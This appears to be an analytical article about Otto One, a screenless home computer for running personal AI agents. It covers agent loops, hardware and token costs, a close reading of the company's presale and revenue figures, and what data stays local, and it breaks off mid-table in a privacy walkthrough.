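# Otto One: a $599 screenless computer for personal AI agents, and its 12,400 presales

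## Personal agents and the machines they run on

Otto One is a small computer without a screen or keyboard, built to run a personal agent day and night. The New York company Otto launched it on 10 November 2026 at $599 and reported 12,400 presales in five months. A personal agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for one person by operating apps, websites and files. With the right logins, it can move a flight by opening the airline's site, changing the booking and entering the new time in the calendar, whereas a chatbot would only explain the airline's rules.

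The practice of buying a separate computer to run a personal agent spread in 2026, largely through OpenClaw, a free agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. OpenClaw's code and manuals are public, and they show how an agent works and how powerful a computer it needs.

### The working loop

An agent repeats one cycle until its task is over. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides the cycle into intake, context assembly, model inference (running a trained model to produce an answer), tool execution, and saving a record.

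Suppose the owner writes from a phone, "Move Thursday's dentist appointment to next week." The host program, the part of the agent on the owner's machine, receives the message and finds the conversation it belongs to. It then sends the model one long text containing standing instructions, notes saved on earlier days, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new request. The model returns either a reply for the owner or a structured request to use a tool, for instance to list Thursday's calendar entries. If it returns a tool request, the host program checks that the request has the right form, carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text to the model. The next output may be a request to open the dentist's booking page, and the one after that a request to click on a free slot. When an output contains no tool request, the program delivers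 the reply and writes the record to disk.

In this arrangement, the model only produces text. The host program holds the logins and carries out the model's requests, so a request can be checked before anything happens. In OpenClaw, for example, a plug-in can block a tool call before it runs. OpenClaw also handles one run at a time within a conversation, so that two tasks do not overwrite each other's records. By default it allows each attempt with a model up to 48 hours, which suggests how long its developers think a job might last.

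A timer can also start the cycle, without a message from the owner. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, describes OpenClaw as a set of instructions, a connector to services such as Slack and email, and a timer. The timer let the researcher's agent send a briefing every morning and a reminder about work twice a week without prompting. OpenClaw has a regular check-in called the "heartbeat". At each heartbeat, the program looks for tasks that are due. It skips the heartbeat if there are none or during quiet hours set by the owner.

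### Tokens and API keys

Language models process and generate text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Model providers, the companies whose servers run the models, commonly charge for each token of input and output. A program accesses a provider's service with an API key, a secret code that also identifies the account to charge.

The loop uses far more tokens than the owner's short request contains. A model ordinarily retains no text between calls, so the agent has to send the earlier text again at every step. In a modest hypothetical case, an agent with 20,000 tokens of instructions, notes and conversation takes twelve steps to change one appointment. The model processes 240,000 tokens, not counting the web pages and calendar entries the agent retrieves along the way. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill but do not eliminate it.

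The Hugging Face researcher spent over $400 in a week on Claude, Anthropic's model. At that rate, ten or eleven days of tokens cost as much as an Otto One. This was a heavy user with an expensive model, and the researcher also reported that a $10-a-month plan from the Chinese provider MiniMax went "very far". An agent's running cost can therefore vary more than a hundredfold with the choice of model and the amount of work. The researcher also mentions people who lost $20 overnight to a badly configured heartbeat.

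According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, owners can pay by the token with an API key or connect an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, in which case the plan's usage limits apply. For Claude on a machine that runs all the time, the developers consider an API key more predictable.

### Hosting an agent and running a model

Discussions of "AI computers" tend to conflate two jobs with very different demands, hosting an agent and running a model. Hosting an agent means keeping its loop running, with a browser, files, logins, a schedule and a network connection. Running a model means doing inference on the machine itself, though inference usually happens on a provider's servers.

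Hosting a personal agent takes little computing power. OpenClaw's developers put the minimum at one processor core, 1 GB of memory and about 500 MB of free disk space, but recommend at least 2 GB of memory because browser automation can use a lot of it. A Raspberry Pi, a bare circuit-board computer popular with hobbyists and schools, is enough. OpenClaw's guide *Raspberry Pi* gives a typical hardware cost of $35 to $80 and explains that such modest hardware is enough because the models run in the cloud. It advises against running models on the Pi itself, since even small ones are too slow to be useful.

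Running a model takes a lot of memory and computation. The machine has to hold the model's parameters, a very large collection of numbers, in fast memory and work through a good share of them for every token it produces. *Run OpenClaw Locally On AMD Ryzen™ AI Max+ Processors and Radeon™ GPUs* (Pirzada, 2026), a guide for the chip maker AMD, reports figures for a machine with 128 GB of memory running a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model. The machine wrote about 45 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read, and took about 19.5 seconds to process 10,000 tokens of input. Input speed matters more for an agent. If that rate held, a new task that began with 30,000 tokens of context would keep the owner waiting about a minute before the first action. A dedicated AMD graphics card cut the time for 10,000 tokens to 4.4 seconds.

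How much hardware is enough depends on how good the model has to be, and advice varies widely. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* pairs graphics cards that have as little as 6 to 8 GB of memory with a model of 4 billion parameters, and cards with 24 GB or more with one of 27 billion. In early 2026, OpenClaw's *Local Models* recommended at least two Mac Studios, Apple's larger desktop, in their most expensive configuration, or an equivalent set of graphics cards, at a cost of about $30,000. It considered a single 24 GB card adequate only for lighter requests, partly for safety reasons. Smaller models are easier to mislead with prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction. NVIDIA sells graphics cards and has a reason to call a modest one sufficient, but open models have also improved since early 2026, so the $30,000 figure is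 probably too high by now. Running a model locally still takes much more expensive hardware than running only the agent. Ghost's Core, a screenless box that runs its own models, costs $3,499, as CzechCrunch's *Elitní hedgeový fond ho nudil* reports. Ghost's founder put the cost of the graphics card alone at $1,700, before a chip shortage raised its price to about $3,200.

So a low price doesn't mean that an agent box is underpowered if the box only hosts the agent. If the agent uses a provider's model, that model runs on the provider's servers, and the text of every step is sent there even though the box is at home.

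### Where an agent can live

An agent that runs on a timer needs a machine that is awake at the scheduled times, reachable when the owner sends a message while away, and able to stay on through jobs that take hours. Cheap hardware can do all this, unlike a closed laptop.

Many people nevertheless start with their own laptop. It costs nothing extra, the files are already there, and the owner can watch the browser as the agent works. OpenClaw's developers call it fine for testing and for periods of active use. But sleep and dropped connections cut the agent off, and system updates interrupt it. A laptop also holds the owner's other files and accounts, which is a lot to expose to experimental software. For that reason, the Hugging Face researcher kept OpenClaw off the work laptop and ran it on a separate small Nvidia computer.

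A rented cloud computer keeps an agent running when a laptop would go to sleep. The owner pays a monthly fee for a share of a server in a data centre, which has a stable connection. OpenClaw's developers suggest this option to anyone who wants round-the-clock reliability or has already had trouble with disconnections. However, the agent's memory and working files are stored on a hosting company's server, and the agent cannot directly reach files kept at home. The browser often runs without a visible window, so the owner has to follow it through screenshots. Someone also has to maintain the server, usually by typing commands over a remote connection.

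A separate box at home stays on like a server but sits on the owner's network. The owner buys it once, can start it with no personal files, and decides what to add. It depends on the household's electricity and broadband, and unless it comes ready-made, the owner has to set it up and keep it updated. OpenClaw's developers recommend but do not require a dedicated machine, for reliability and isolation, and they count a rented server as dedicated. An owner can also combine the options by keeping the host program on a box or server and pairing a laptop with it, so that the agent uses the laptop's screen or files only while the laptop is awake.

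### The Mac mini and the "agent computer"

In early 2026, many enthusiasts used a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer sold without a screen, as the separate box. OpenClaw took its present name on 30 January and by 2 March had 247,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 21 February the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted that "claw" was becoming the general word for agents that live on personal hardware, take orders through messaging apps and can schedule their own tasks. An early user quoted by United Nations University compared the result to "a smart model with eyes and hands at a desk with keyboard and mouse".

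OpenClaw's developers say it needs a Mac only for tools that run solely on Apple's system, such as iMessage, and that a Raspberry Pi is enough for the rest. Even so, demand for Macs to run agents was large enough to come up on Apple's earnings call of 30 April. MacRumors' *Apple's Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) records the chief executive, Tim Cook, calling the Mac mini and Mac Studio "amazing platforms for AI and agentic tools" and admitting that Apple had underestimated demand. He expected the shortage to last for months. Apple then dropped the cheapest Mac mini, and by 2 May the starting price was $799 (Fortune, 2026).

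Cook's remarks are good evidence that people bought Macs for agents, but they don't show how many did. He gave the supply of advanced processors as the main constraint, ahead of demand. The Next Web (2026) adds a shortage of memory chips, which made Macs with 64 GB and 96 GB especially hard to find. Those Macs suit people who want to run models and have far more memory than an agent host needs, but a memory shortage would affect them first whatever buyers wanted them for. A Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Greek newspaper To Vima notes that new models were overdue and that Apple may have been letting stocks run down, although the analyst who raised this still thought unexpected demand was the likelier cause.

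AMD's *Agent Computers*, published on 13 March 2026, introduced the "agent computer" as a device for running a person's AI agents full-time, at home or in an office. The owner sends it tasks through WhatsApp or Slack instead of sitting in front of it. AMD says a personal computer runs your apps, while an agent computer runs agents that use the apps for you. The post ends with a link to instructions for installing OpenClaw and a warning to put it on a separate, clean PC that holds no personal data.

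So far the definition covers only hosting, and a Raspberry Pi would meet it. But AMD also asserts in the post that powerful agents need powerful computers. Its product page, *Agent Computers*, adds this to the definition. As well as being small and always on, the machine should have the computing power and large memory needed for inference. AMD sells processors with those properties. It gives valid reasons for running models at home, namely more control over private data and more predictable costs, and it allows for machines that also use the cloud. But the machine needs this hardware only if the model runs on it, and OpenClaw's own manuals show that the model can run elsewhere.

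The term is more useful when defined more loosely, as a machine whose main job is to host an agent that the owner instructs from another device. Other companies already use it for their own products. DIGITIMES's *A new kind of computer emerges for the age of AI agents*, from April 2026, describes an "Agent Computer" by the Chinese startup Zettlab that has no screen, keyboard or mouse and is controlled from a phone. It was unclear that spring whether ordinary households wanted such a machine. Three days after AMD's post, IT Channel Oxygen's *Mass market ‘not quite ready’ for AMD’s Agent Computer* (2026) reported an analyst's doubts in its headline, and many of the industry sources for the DIGITIMES article expected the first buyers to be developers and knowledge workers.

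## What Otto launched

In *The world's biggest tech companies are betting big on computers that control*, CNN's Lisa Eadicicco (2026) described developers who left OpenClaw running at home and checked on it by text message while they did other work. They had chosen the computer, installed the agent and connected the messaging app themselves. Otto turns this habit into a product by selling the computer, system software and phone app together.

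Jake Trefethen, the chief executive, and Quinn Finney founded Otto. Trefethen calls Otto One the most personal computer ever made, according to *Otto представляет Otto One*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT that draws on the hardware site TechPowerUp. Otto has taken no money from institutional venture capital funds. The company reports talks with more than 25 distributors about selling the machine in shops in Europe, the Asia-Pacific region, Australia, New Zealand and Mexico, and early conversations with corporate customers. Such talks often end without a deal, so they are better evidence of Otto's ambition than of its reach.

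Otto's finances matter more to a buyer than those of an ordinary small-PC maker, because Otto's servers relay messages between the phone and the computer, and Otto supplies the software updates. If the company failed, the hardware would still work as a computer, but the owner would probably need another way to reach the agent.

### The hardware

Otto One comes in two versions. The $599 version has 8 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage, and the $799 version has 16 GB and 512 GB. Buyers who pay in full when ordering get 20% off, so they pay about $479 or $639. The case is 112 mm square and 38 mm high, a little smaller than the current Mac mini. The machine has no fan, so it is silent.

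The processor is an Intel N95, a cheap chip from early 2023 with four cores, all of the slower, power-saving type. Starry Hope's *Intel N95 Mini PCs*, a guide to small computers, puts the chip's speed on a single task at about that of an older third-generation Intel Core i5. The guide says this is enough for office documents, 4K video and a browser with more than 15 tabs open, and that hobbyists use such machines as small home servers. Hosting an agent is similar work. The computer spends much of a task waiting for a model provider's response, and the most demanding thing it does in between is probably loading a web page.

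The chip struggles with long, heavy jobs such as video editing and software compilation (turning code into a runnable program), according to Starry Hope. Slow compilation could matter to some buyers, because Otto connects to GitHub. An agent on Otto could edit a large program without trouble, since the AI model runs elsewhere, but compiling that program could take a long time.

The N95 is also a slightly odd choice for a case without a fan. Intel rates it at 15 watts, a measure of the heat the cooling must remove under sustained load. The similar N100 is rated at 6 watts and scores within one per cent of the N95 on PassMark, a common speed test. If a fanless case can't shed heat fast enough, the processor slows down, though an agent that works in short bursts may never reach that point. Either chip uses little power. A chip drawing 15 watts nonstop for a year would use about 131 kilowatt-hours,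 and an agent host is idle most of the time.

Both versions have far more memory than hosting requires. OpenClaw's developers recommend 2 GB, and the cheaper Otto One has 8 GB. The extra $200 buys room for several agents or many browser pages at once, and space for the owner's files. It doesn't make the agent more capable, because that depends mainly on the model. This type of processor doesn't support much more memory. Starry Hope's *Intel N97 Mini PCs*, on a close relative of the N95, gives 16 GB as the official maximum for the whole family.

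The same guide explains why Otto One is a poor machine for running a model. These chips have a single memory channel, which can deliver about 38 GB per second with the fastest memory they officially support. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size that NVIDIA pairs with 24 GB graphics cards, occupies 13.5 GB when compressed to half a byte per parameter. The cheaper Otto One couldn't hold it. The more expensive one would have about 2.5 GB left for the operating system, the browser and the agent. The model would write fewer than three tokens per second at best, because an ordinary model has to read all its parameters for each token. A much smaller model would fit and write faster, but it would also be less capable and easier to mislead. Otto has announced a separate line, Otto Pro, for people who want to run the model at home.

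### What "screenless" means

The Otto One has no screen, so its owner uses the Otto app on a phone or another computer to give the agent instructions and follow its work from anywhere with an internet connection.

Users give Otto One commands through the app, and the device could sit in a cupboard next to the router. It has no screen, but it isn't a smart speaker, which listens for commands in a room. According to Eadicicco, people have mostly used assistants such as Alexa and Siri to set alarms and play music.

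Otto One also has little in common with the "screenless" device that OpenAI is developing with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. *OpenAI just confirmed its first hardware prototype, built with Jony Ive* (Jacobs) describes a portable object with several cameras and microphones, meant to observe its surroundings and learn from them. Otto One learns about its owner through messages, files and connected accounts. It can still learn a great deal this way, since a mailbox may reveal more about a person than a camera on a desk.

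Larger companies have kept the screen. In June 2026 Nvidia announced the RTX Spark, a chip for Windows laptops that is supposed to run agents without the cloud, and Dell, HP and Lenovo planned to sell laptops with it from the autumn. Experts told Eadicicco that these laptops would probably be expensive. Otto keeps its price down by leaving out the display and the hardware for running models, both of which the owner can get elsewhere. David Naranjo of the market research firm Counterpoint Research raised another objection to the laptops, that AI has "not yet become indispensable" to consumers. This objection applies equally to Otto's $599 computer.

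Because the Otto One has no screen, its owner can't watch the browser and take the mouse when the agent gets stuck, as they could on a laptop, and has to help through the app instead. Websites often require a code sent by text message or proof that the visitor is human, and an agent that meets such a request would have to stop until its owner responds on their phone.

### Setting it up

The owner plugs in the box, pairs it with the Otto app and starts a conversation with the agent. Pairing links the phone to that box so the two can exchange encrypted messages. Someone building the same thing on a Raspberry Pi has to install an operating system and the agent, enter the API keys and set up secure remote access. Otto has done most of that work in advance. This convenience is a large part of what it sells, since Starry Hope lists small PCs with the same processor at $150 to $399.

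Unpairing erases the owner's data with one click, which is useful to anyone who sells the box or gives it away. The agent's memory, the chat history and the automations are stored on the box, so an owner who unpairs it without another copy would have to teach a new agent everything again.

The agent needs access to a model to work, and *Otto представляет Otto One* describes two ways to pay for that access. The owner can buy model use through the Otto app and pay for what the agent consumes. Or the owner can enter API keys from a model provider, then pay the provider for use and Otto a fixed monthly fee. The second option suits people who already have an account with a provider or want to see its prices directly.

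### What the agent has to work with

The box runs Otto OS, which Otto built on Debian, a free version of Linux. The agent has a browser, a file system, applications and ready-made connections to more than 2,000 services, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Drive, Microsoft 365, Slack, Discord, WhatsApp, Telegram, Notion and GitHub. Otto's gateway, which sits between the agent and the models, controls which models the agent may use and how many tokens it may use.

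An agent can reach a service through a connection or a browser. With a connection, it sends a structured request, such as "list Thursday's events", and gets back a short, orderly answer. With a browser, it has to load the calendar page, find the right day and click. The connection is usually faster, uses fewer tokens and is less likely to break when the site changes its design. But the browser also works on websites for which nobody has built a connection, such as those of dentists, town halls and small shops.

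The figure of 2,000 services is therefore less informative than it seems. Most people use a few dozen at most, and a connection can be limited. A mail connection, for example, might let an agent read messages but not search, draft, send or file them. Buyers would do better to check what the agent can do in the five or six services that matter to them.

The services that Otto names suggest office work with mail, appointments, documents, team chat and code. AMD's *What are Agent Computers?* gives an example of a job an agent computer could do overnight: check a business's key figures, pick out three things that need attention, draft replies to the most urgent messages and prepare a briefing for the first meeting. On Otto One, such a job could use the owner's calendar, Gmail, Slack and Drive, which would require standing access to all four accounts. The owner would wake up to a notification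 on the phone.

The quality of the briefing depends mostly on the model. TweakTown's *OpenClaw* compares the agent software to a steering wheel and the model to the rest of the car. Its reviewer, who tried OpenClaw on a small PC with 128 GB of memory, stresses that the model has to be good at tool calls. A model that gets the format of a call slightly wrong can write a good plan and then fail to carry it out. So two people with identical Otto Ones could have very different experiences if one picked a cheap model to save on tokens.

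Otto says its platform supports the main AI models and open agent frameworks. A framework is ready-made code for the agent's loop, and OpenClaw is the best-known open one. Otto's claim is general, so anyone who relies on a particular framework may want to ask about it before ordering. If the claim is true, owners could keep the box and replace the agent software as better versions appear, which would be useful because agent software changes quickly.

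### The Technobezz review

The technology site Technobezz reviewed Otto One in November 2026 and gave it 7.9 out of 10. Otto supplied the unit, so the reviewer didn't get it the way a customer would, and the site may earn a commission when readers buy through its links. Both practices are common in technology journalism, and neither makes a verdict false.

The score is also harder to interpret than one for a laptop or a phone, because it partly reflects the model connected to the machine, which the owner can change and the provider can replace without notice. Otto's main promise is that the machine will keep working unattended for months, through broadband failures, expired logins and software updates. A review published in the launch month can hardly test that. The best evidence will have to come from customers, and there are still few of them. Otto reports shipping just over 1,000 machines,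 according to *Otto представляет Otto One*.

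## What "12,400 presold" means

Otto had shipped just over 1,000 machines when it reported 12,400 presales. It uses "presold" for a unit that someone has ordered before delivery. Buyers can pay in full at once with a 20% discount, which comes to at least $479, or leave a refundable $20 deposit and pay the rest later. Both kinds of order can count as presold, even though a buyer who left a deposit can still drop out and get the $20 back.

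### From reservation to revenue

A refundable deposit reserves a place in the queue, and often a price, without obliging the customer to buy anything. For example, Mondo Robotics' *Refund policy* describes a $10 deposit as "a refundable reservation, not a final purchase". The deposit secures a price of $499 instead of $799, and the customer can cancel for any reason before paying the remaining $489. Mondo has separate terms for Kickstarter backers.

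A paid order is a much stronger commitment, but the seller hasn't earned the money yet. In the US, the Financial Accounting Standards Board's ASC 606, *Revenue from Contracts with Customers*, requires a company to recognise revenue from a product when it transfers control of the product to the customer. Signs that the customer has control include possession, legal title and bearing the risk of loss or damage. For a product sent by courier, control passes at shipment or at delivery, depending on the terms of sale. Until then, a prepayment is a liability because the company owes the customer a machine or a refund.

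Booked revenue is a looser figure that counts the value of all orders taken, even if the company hasn't collected the money or shipped the goods. IT Brief, a technology news site, put Otto's at $6.9 million for the 12,400 units, or about $556 each. At that average, shipping 1,000 machines would bring in about $560,000 of recognised revenue, about a twelfth of the booked amount. This is a rough estimate, because Otto would have to subtract expected returns and might have to spread part of the price over time if it also covers software updates and message relaying.

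Committed orders can far exceed recognised revenue for years. Agility Robotics, a humanoid robot maker that recently joined the Nasdaq, has more than $300 million in committed orders for its next robot, conditional on the robot meeting agreed milestones and specifications. Its 2025 revenue was about $1.78 million, according to da Costa in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*. Even that revenue needs scrutiny, since about 64% of it came from related parties, and more than half reportedly came from five robots bought by one of Agility's own investors. Otto's customers are presumably more ordinary, and a $599 computer is much easier to deliver than a humanoid robot. But unlike Agility's customers, people who have put down $20 for an Otto have not signed a commitment.

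### Two sets of figures

IT Brief and *Otto представляет Otto One*, the Russian report drawn from TechPowerUp, give different versions of Otto's numbers. The averages and percentages in the table are calculated from the published figures.

| | IT Brief | *Otto представляет Otto One* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | five months | six months |
| Units | 12,400 | 15,000 |
| Booked revenue | $6.9 million | $9 million |
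| Average per unit | $556 | $600 |
| Units shipped | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Share shipped | about 8% | about 7% |
| Current weekly orders | about $750,000 | about $750,000 |
| Distributors in talks | over 10 | over 25 |

The six-month version is probably the later one, because it covers a longer period and has higher figures for units, revenue and distributors. The order has to be inferred, since neither version dates its count. The weekly orders and the number of machines shipped are the same in both, although a month of selling and shipping should have changed them. "Over 1,000" could cover 1,050 machines in one month and 1,900 in the next, or Otto may have updated only some of the numbers in its announcement.

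In the Russian text, Otto sold 15,000 "branded" devices for $9 million in "planned" revenue. The Russian word for "branded" looks much like the word for "reserved", so it may be a mistake for "reserved". "Planned" revenue would fit that reading, since it can describe money a company expects to receive. If the reading is right, the six-month version doesn't describe 15,000 completed sales either, despite the word "sold".

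Otto's conversations with distributors rose from more than 10 to more than 25, which suggests interest, or at least more sales outreach. A distributor would buy the machines at a wholesale price below $599 and resell them to shops. If Otto signs such deals, its unit count could jump while its revenue per unit falls, and some of the machines counted as sold would still be in warehouses, waiting for a customer.

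### Working back from the average price

The averages give some idea of how many people had paid. An Otto One costs $599 or $799 at list price, and $479 or $639 with the prepayment discount. An average of $556 is below the lowest list price, so the total must include at least some orders at the discounted price.

If Otto valued deposit orders at list price and prepaid orders at the discounted price, and these four prices applied throughout the presale, about 36% of orders would have to be prepaid to bring the average down to $556, even if everyone chose the cheaper version. The share would be higher if some people chose the more expensive one. On these assumptions, at least about 4,400 of the 12,400 customers had paid in full, and Otto had taken in about $2.3 million, including the other customers' deposits.

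In the worst case, all 12,400 orders were $20 deposits and Otto collected $248,000, less than 4% of the booked amount. This is still possible, because the assumptions behind the better estimate could be wrong. Otto may have offered lower prices early in the presale, or it may have valued every reservation at the discounted price. In the best case, everyone prepaid and Otto collected the full $6.9 million, which would mean that nearly half the customers chose the more expensive version.

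The difference matters because Otto has no institutional venture capital behind it, so customers' money may have to pay for much of the production. Small PCs with the same processor start at about $150 in shops. At that price, $248,000 would buy about 1,650 machines, and $2.3 million would buy about 15,000. Otto's costs are surely different, as it also has to pay for software, support and servers. But thousands of prepaid orders could finance most of a production run, while a company with only deposits would need to borrow or find investors.

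The same calculation doesn't work for the six-month figures, because an average of $600 per unit is what Otto would get if everyone had reserved the cheaper version at list price and nobody had prepaid. The six-month figures also fit badly with the earlier ones. Between the two sets, orders rose by 2,600 units and $2.1 million, or about $808 per extra unit, which is more than the most expensive Otto One costs.

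Rounding could explain this only if it was coarse. If Otto rounded to the nearest hundred units and hundred thousand dollars, the extra units averaged at least $740 each, so most of the late customers must have bought the more expensive version without the discount. If the later figures are rounded to the nearest thousand units and million dollars, the average could be from about $490 to $1,290, a range that includes every Otto One price except the discounted $479. Sales of the more expensive Otto Pro are a less likely explanation, since the Russian report says its preorders open on 10 November.

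A change of method would explain the gap more simply. At the $599 list price, 15,000 units come to $8,985,000, which rounds to $9 million. But 12,400 units come to $7.4 million, well above the published $6.9 million. The earlier total may therefore reflect discounts, while the later one may just be units multiplied by list price. In that case, the $9 million overstates what Otto will collect even if every customer completes the purchase.

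### The $39 million run rate

Otto also reports about $750,000 in new orders a week, which *Otto представляет Otto One* multiplies by 52 to get $39 million a year. This figure, called an annualised run rate, is the total Otto would reach if weekly orders stayed the same for a year. It is not a record of past sales or a forecast that allows for change.

Run rates work best for subscriptions. A customer who pays $20 a month will probably pay again next month, so this month's income is a good guide to next month's. A customer who buys an Otto One has no reason to buy another the following week. To reach $39 million at $600 each, Otto would need about 65,000 orders in a year, nearly all from new customers. Its income from model use and monthly fees could recur as a run rate implies, but only if customers receive their machines and keep using them.

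The weekly figure of $750,000 is also high by Otto's own standards. Over six months, $9 million averages about $346,000 a week, less than half as much, and annualises to $18 million. There may be a good reason for the difference, since a new company's orders often grow from month to month and a product launch brings extra press coverage.

Comparing the two versions gives a rough check on whether orders had doubled. If the counts were a month apart, Otto added about 600 units a week between them, hardly more than its average of about 570 over the first five months. At $750,000 a week, it would have added at least 1,250 units a week. The figures are consistent if the counts were only two or three weeks apart, which is possible because "five months" and "six months" are round numbers. Orders may also have sped up only at the very end. Without dates for the counts, $39 million is best treated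 as the upper end of what Otto's order book supports.

Production is a more immediate limit. After the first 1,000 or so shipments, Otto still had about 14,000 machines to deliver by the later count. Clearing that backlog in three months would take almost 1,100 machines a week, more than Otto had reported shipping in total by the launch. New orders at the claimed rate would add about 1,250 a week. Contract manufacturers make small PCs in far larger numbers, so the goal isn't unrealistic, but it requires money up front and software that works on thousands of home networks at once.

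### What became of earlier orders

Two AI devices from 2024 show that early orders can be a poor predictor of lasting use. The Humane AI Pin, a wearable assistant, cost $699 plus $24 a month. Humane hoped to sell 100,000 in its first year. In August 2024 The Verge reported that it had shipped about 10,000, that returns had outpaced sales since May, and that only about 7,000 were still with customers. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, and at the end of that month Humane switched off the servers the Pin depended on. Owners could no longer use it for calls, messages or questions to the assistant, and only recent buyers could get refunds.

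The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld device that was supposed to operate apps for its owner, sold much better. Rabbit took 10,000 orders on the first day in January 2024 and eventually sold about 100,000 units. By September its founder, Jesse Lyu, put the number of active users at about 5,000, which the press widely reported as a daily count. Critics had found that the R1 did few of the promised tasks well and that a phone could do most of them.

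Both companies delivered devices to people who had ordered them, so their trouble came after the stage Otto has reached. But these are two of the best-known failures in consumer AI, so we can't infer from them how often such devices fail. Models have also become much better at operating software since 2024. Otto One has an advantage over both devices because its owner keeps using a phone and can connect a better model when one appears. But it relies on its maker's servers, as the Pin did.

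More recent campaigns have sold to people who want an agent at home. Tiiny AI (2026) reported $1,009,664 in pledges from 728 Kickstarter backers within five hours of its 11 March launch. The average pledge was about $1,387, close to the $1,399 early price of its pocket-sized computer, so nearly all of the backers must have been ordering a device. About 70% of them were in the United States. Tiiny estimated delivery for August 2026. Otto's 12,400 orders averaged about 80 a day, a slower pace even though Otto costs less than half as much, but most people who order in the first hours of a campaign were already waiting for it.

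Tiiny also took $9.90 deposits on its own website, which locked in a price of $1,299. Tiiny thus gave its best price to the people who had committed the least. Otto gives its discount to customers who pay in full, so its prepaid orders are a better sign of serious demand than Tiiny deposits. Tiiny's headline million consisted of Kickstarter pledges. If Tiiny had counted its deposits as booked revenue, each $9.90 would have added $1,299 to the total, about 130 times the cash received. For an Otto deposit, the multiple is about 30.

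Otto's $20 deposit is 3.3% of its $599 price, which is not unusually small. Mondo asks for 2%, Tiiny asked for less than 1%, and Panda's *The World's First Personal AI Computer* offers a $2,997 machine for a $100 deposit, also 3.3%. Panda refunds the deposit until the machine ships, and shipping begins only in December 2027. Customers who reserve one therefore have more than a year to see what else comes out, with only $100 tied up. Some will keep their reservations just for that reason, so such orders are a weak guide to how many people will pay.

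Olares is a more encouraging example. Its $3,999 home AI computer raised over $2.3 million from more than 800 Kickstarter backers, and its timeline lists the first two batches as fulfilled in February 2026, a month after the campaign raised the money. Olares could ship this quickly because it had removed most of the development risk before launching the campaign in December. It had finished its engineering validation tests, which check that a prototype works, in May 2025, and its design validation tests, which check the intended final design, in October. Otto's first 1,000 shipments suggest that its design is also past that stage. But Otto's backlog is many times larger than Olares's entire campaign, and delivering the computers doesn't prove that their owners will use them.

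### Delays and refunds

American customers who prepay have some legal protection. The Federal Trade Commission's Mail, Internet, or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule requires a seller to have a reasonable basis to believe it can ship within the time it advertises. If the seller gives no time, the limit is 30 days after it receives a complete order with payment.

A seller that can't meet the date has to tell the customer and offer a choice between waiting and cancelling for a full refund. If the new date is no more than 30 days later, the seller may treat silence as agreement to wait. For a longer or indefinite delay, or any delay after the first, it generally needs the customer's express consent, and without that it must cancel the order and return the money. Once a customer cancels, the refund is normally due within seven working days. The rule doesn't set a maximum wait, so a company can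 lawfully take a year if it has good reason to promise that date or its customers keep agreeing to new ones.

It is less clear whether the rule applies to a $20 deposit. The rule covers orders with full or partial payment, and depending on the terms, a deposit might count as partial payment or only as a fee for a place in the queue. This matters little in practice to Otto's customers, because the deposit is small and refundable.

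Neither the rule nor a promise of refunds is worth much if a company runs out of money. Customers would then have to claim through the bankruptcy court or ask their card company to reverse the charge, usually within a time limit. The 20% discount compensates them for this risk. On the cheaper Otto One, a customer who prepays saves $120 but has $459 more at stake than someone who leaves a deposit. If the only danger were that Otto failed and nobody got anything back, prepaying would be the better deal as long as the chance of failure was below about one in five. Someone who isn't sure they want an agent computer would need better odds, because leaving the $20 deposit also lets them read what the first thousand owners think before deciding.

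## What stays on the device and what leaves it

Otto markets the device partly by arguing that something as personal as an agent shouldn't live in someone else's data centre. According to *Otto представляет Otto One*, the agent's memory, credentials and context remain on the owner's hardware. That fits the design for memory, but it can't be literally true of context, because the agent sends its context to the model at every step, and the model doesn't run on Otto One.

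### Three meanings of "local"

An agent can be local in its storage, its actions or its inference. With local storage, its memory, chat history and logins sit on a disk in the owner's home. With local action, the program that opens the browser, edits files and contacts services runs on the owner's machine. With local inference, the model runs there too, so no model provider receives the prompt.

Products combine these properties differently. OS3, from the maker of the Rabbit R1, operates the owner's computers but keeps conversations and memory on Rabbit's servers, according to Help Net Security's *Rabbit's new OS lives in the cloud and borrows your laptop* (2026). OpenAI's Dots, personal agents announced on 29 September, each work on their own cloud computer, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. Otto claims that Otto One stores data and acts locally. *Agents on the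 Desktop* reports that OpenCoworker, a free desktop agent, saves its memory on the owner's computer and can use a model there, so it can have all three properties. Even then, an agent that books a dentist appointment has to give the dentist the patient's name.

A company can process data on its servers without saving it there, so a promise about storage doesn't establish that the data stays on the device. ChatGPT's desktop app, for example, can now work with a Mac owner's Apple Messages. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* relays OpenAI's statement that message content stays on the user's computer and that the company doesn't save it on its servers. But a model in a data centre has to receive a message before it can summarise it.

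A separate box protects whatever the owner never connects to it. PlugOS makes this the main selling point of PlugClaw, a $149 device that gives an agent its own hardware. In *PlugClaw Now Shipping Worldwide* (2026), it promises that the agent has no access to the photos, contacts and documents on the owner's phone. An Otto One also starts empty, but once the owner connects Gmail, the agent can read the owner's email.

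Restricting who holds the keys can also protect privacy, wherever the computer is. Bee, an Amazon-owned maker of a wearable microphone, runs a personal agent this way. *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence for an Always-On Personal Agent* (Korshakov, 2026) describes keys that stay on the user's device and "attested" workloads, meaning the server must prove which program it is running. Such a system is harder to build and check than a computer kept at home, but it could expose less text than a home computer that sends everything to an ordinary model provider.

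### One request from phone to dentist

Suppose the owner types, "Find a dental check-up next week that fits my calendar." The table shows how an Otto One handles the request, assuming the encryption works as Otto describes.

| Stage | Who can read the content | What others can observe |
|---|---|---|
| The owner types the request | The phone and the Otto app | Nothing yet |
| Otto's relay carries it to the box | Nobody on the way | Otto: the time, the size, and which phone contacted which box |
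| The box adds instructions and memory | Otto OS and the agent software | Nothing |
| The box consults the model | The model provider, and perhaps Otto | The broadband company: which server the box contacted |
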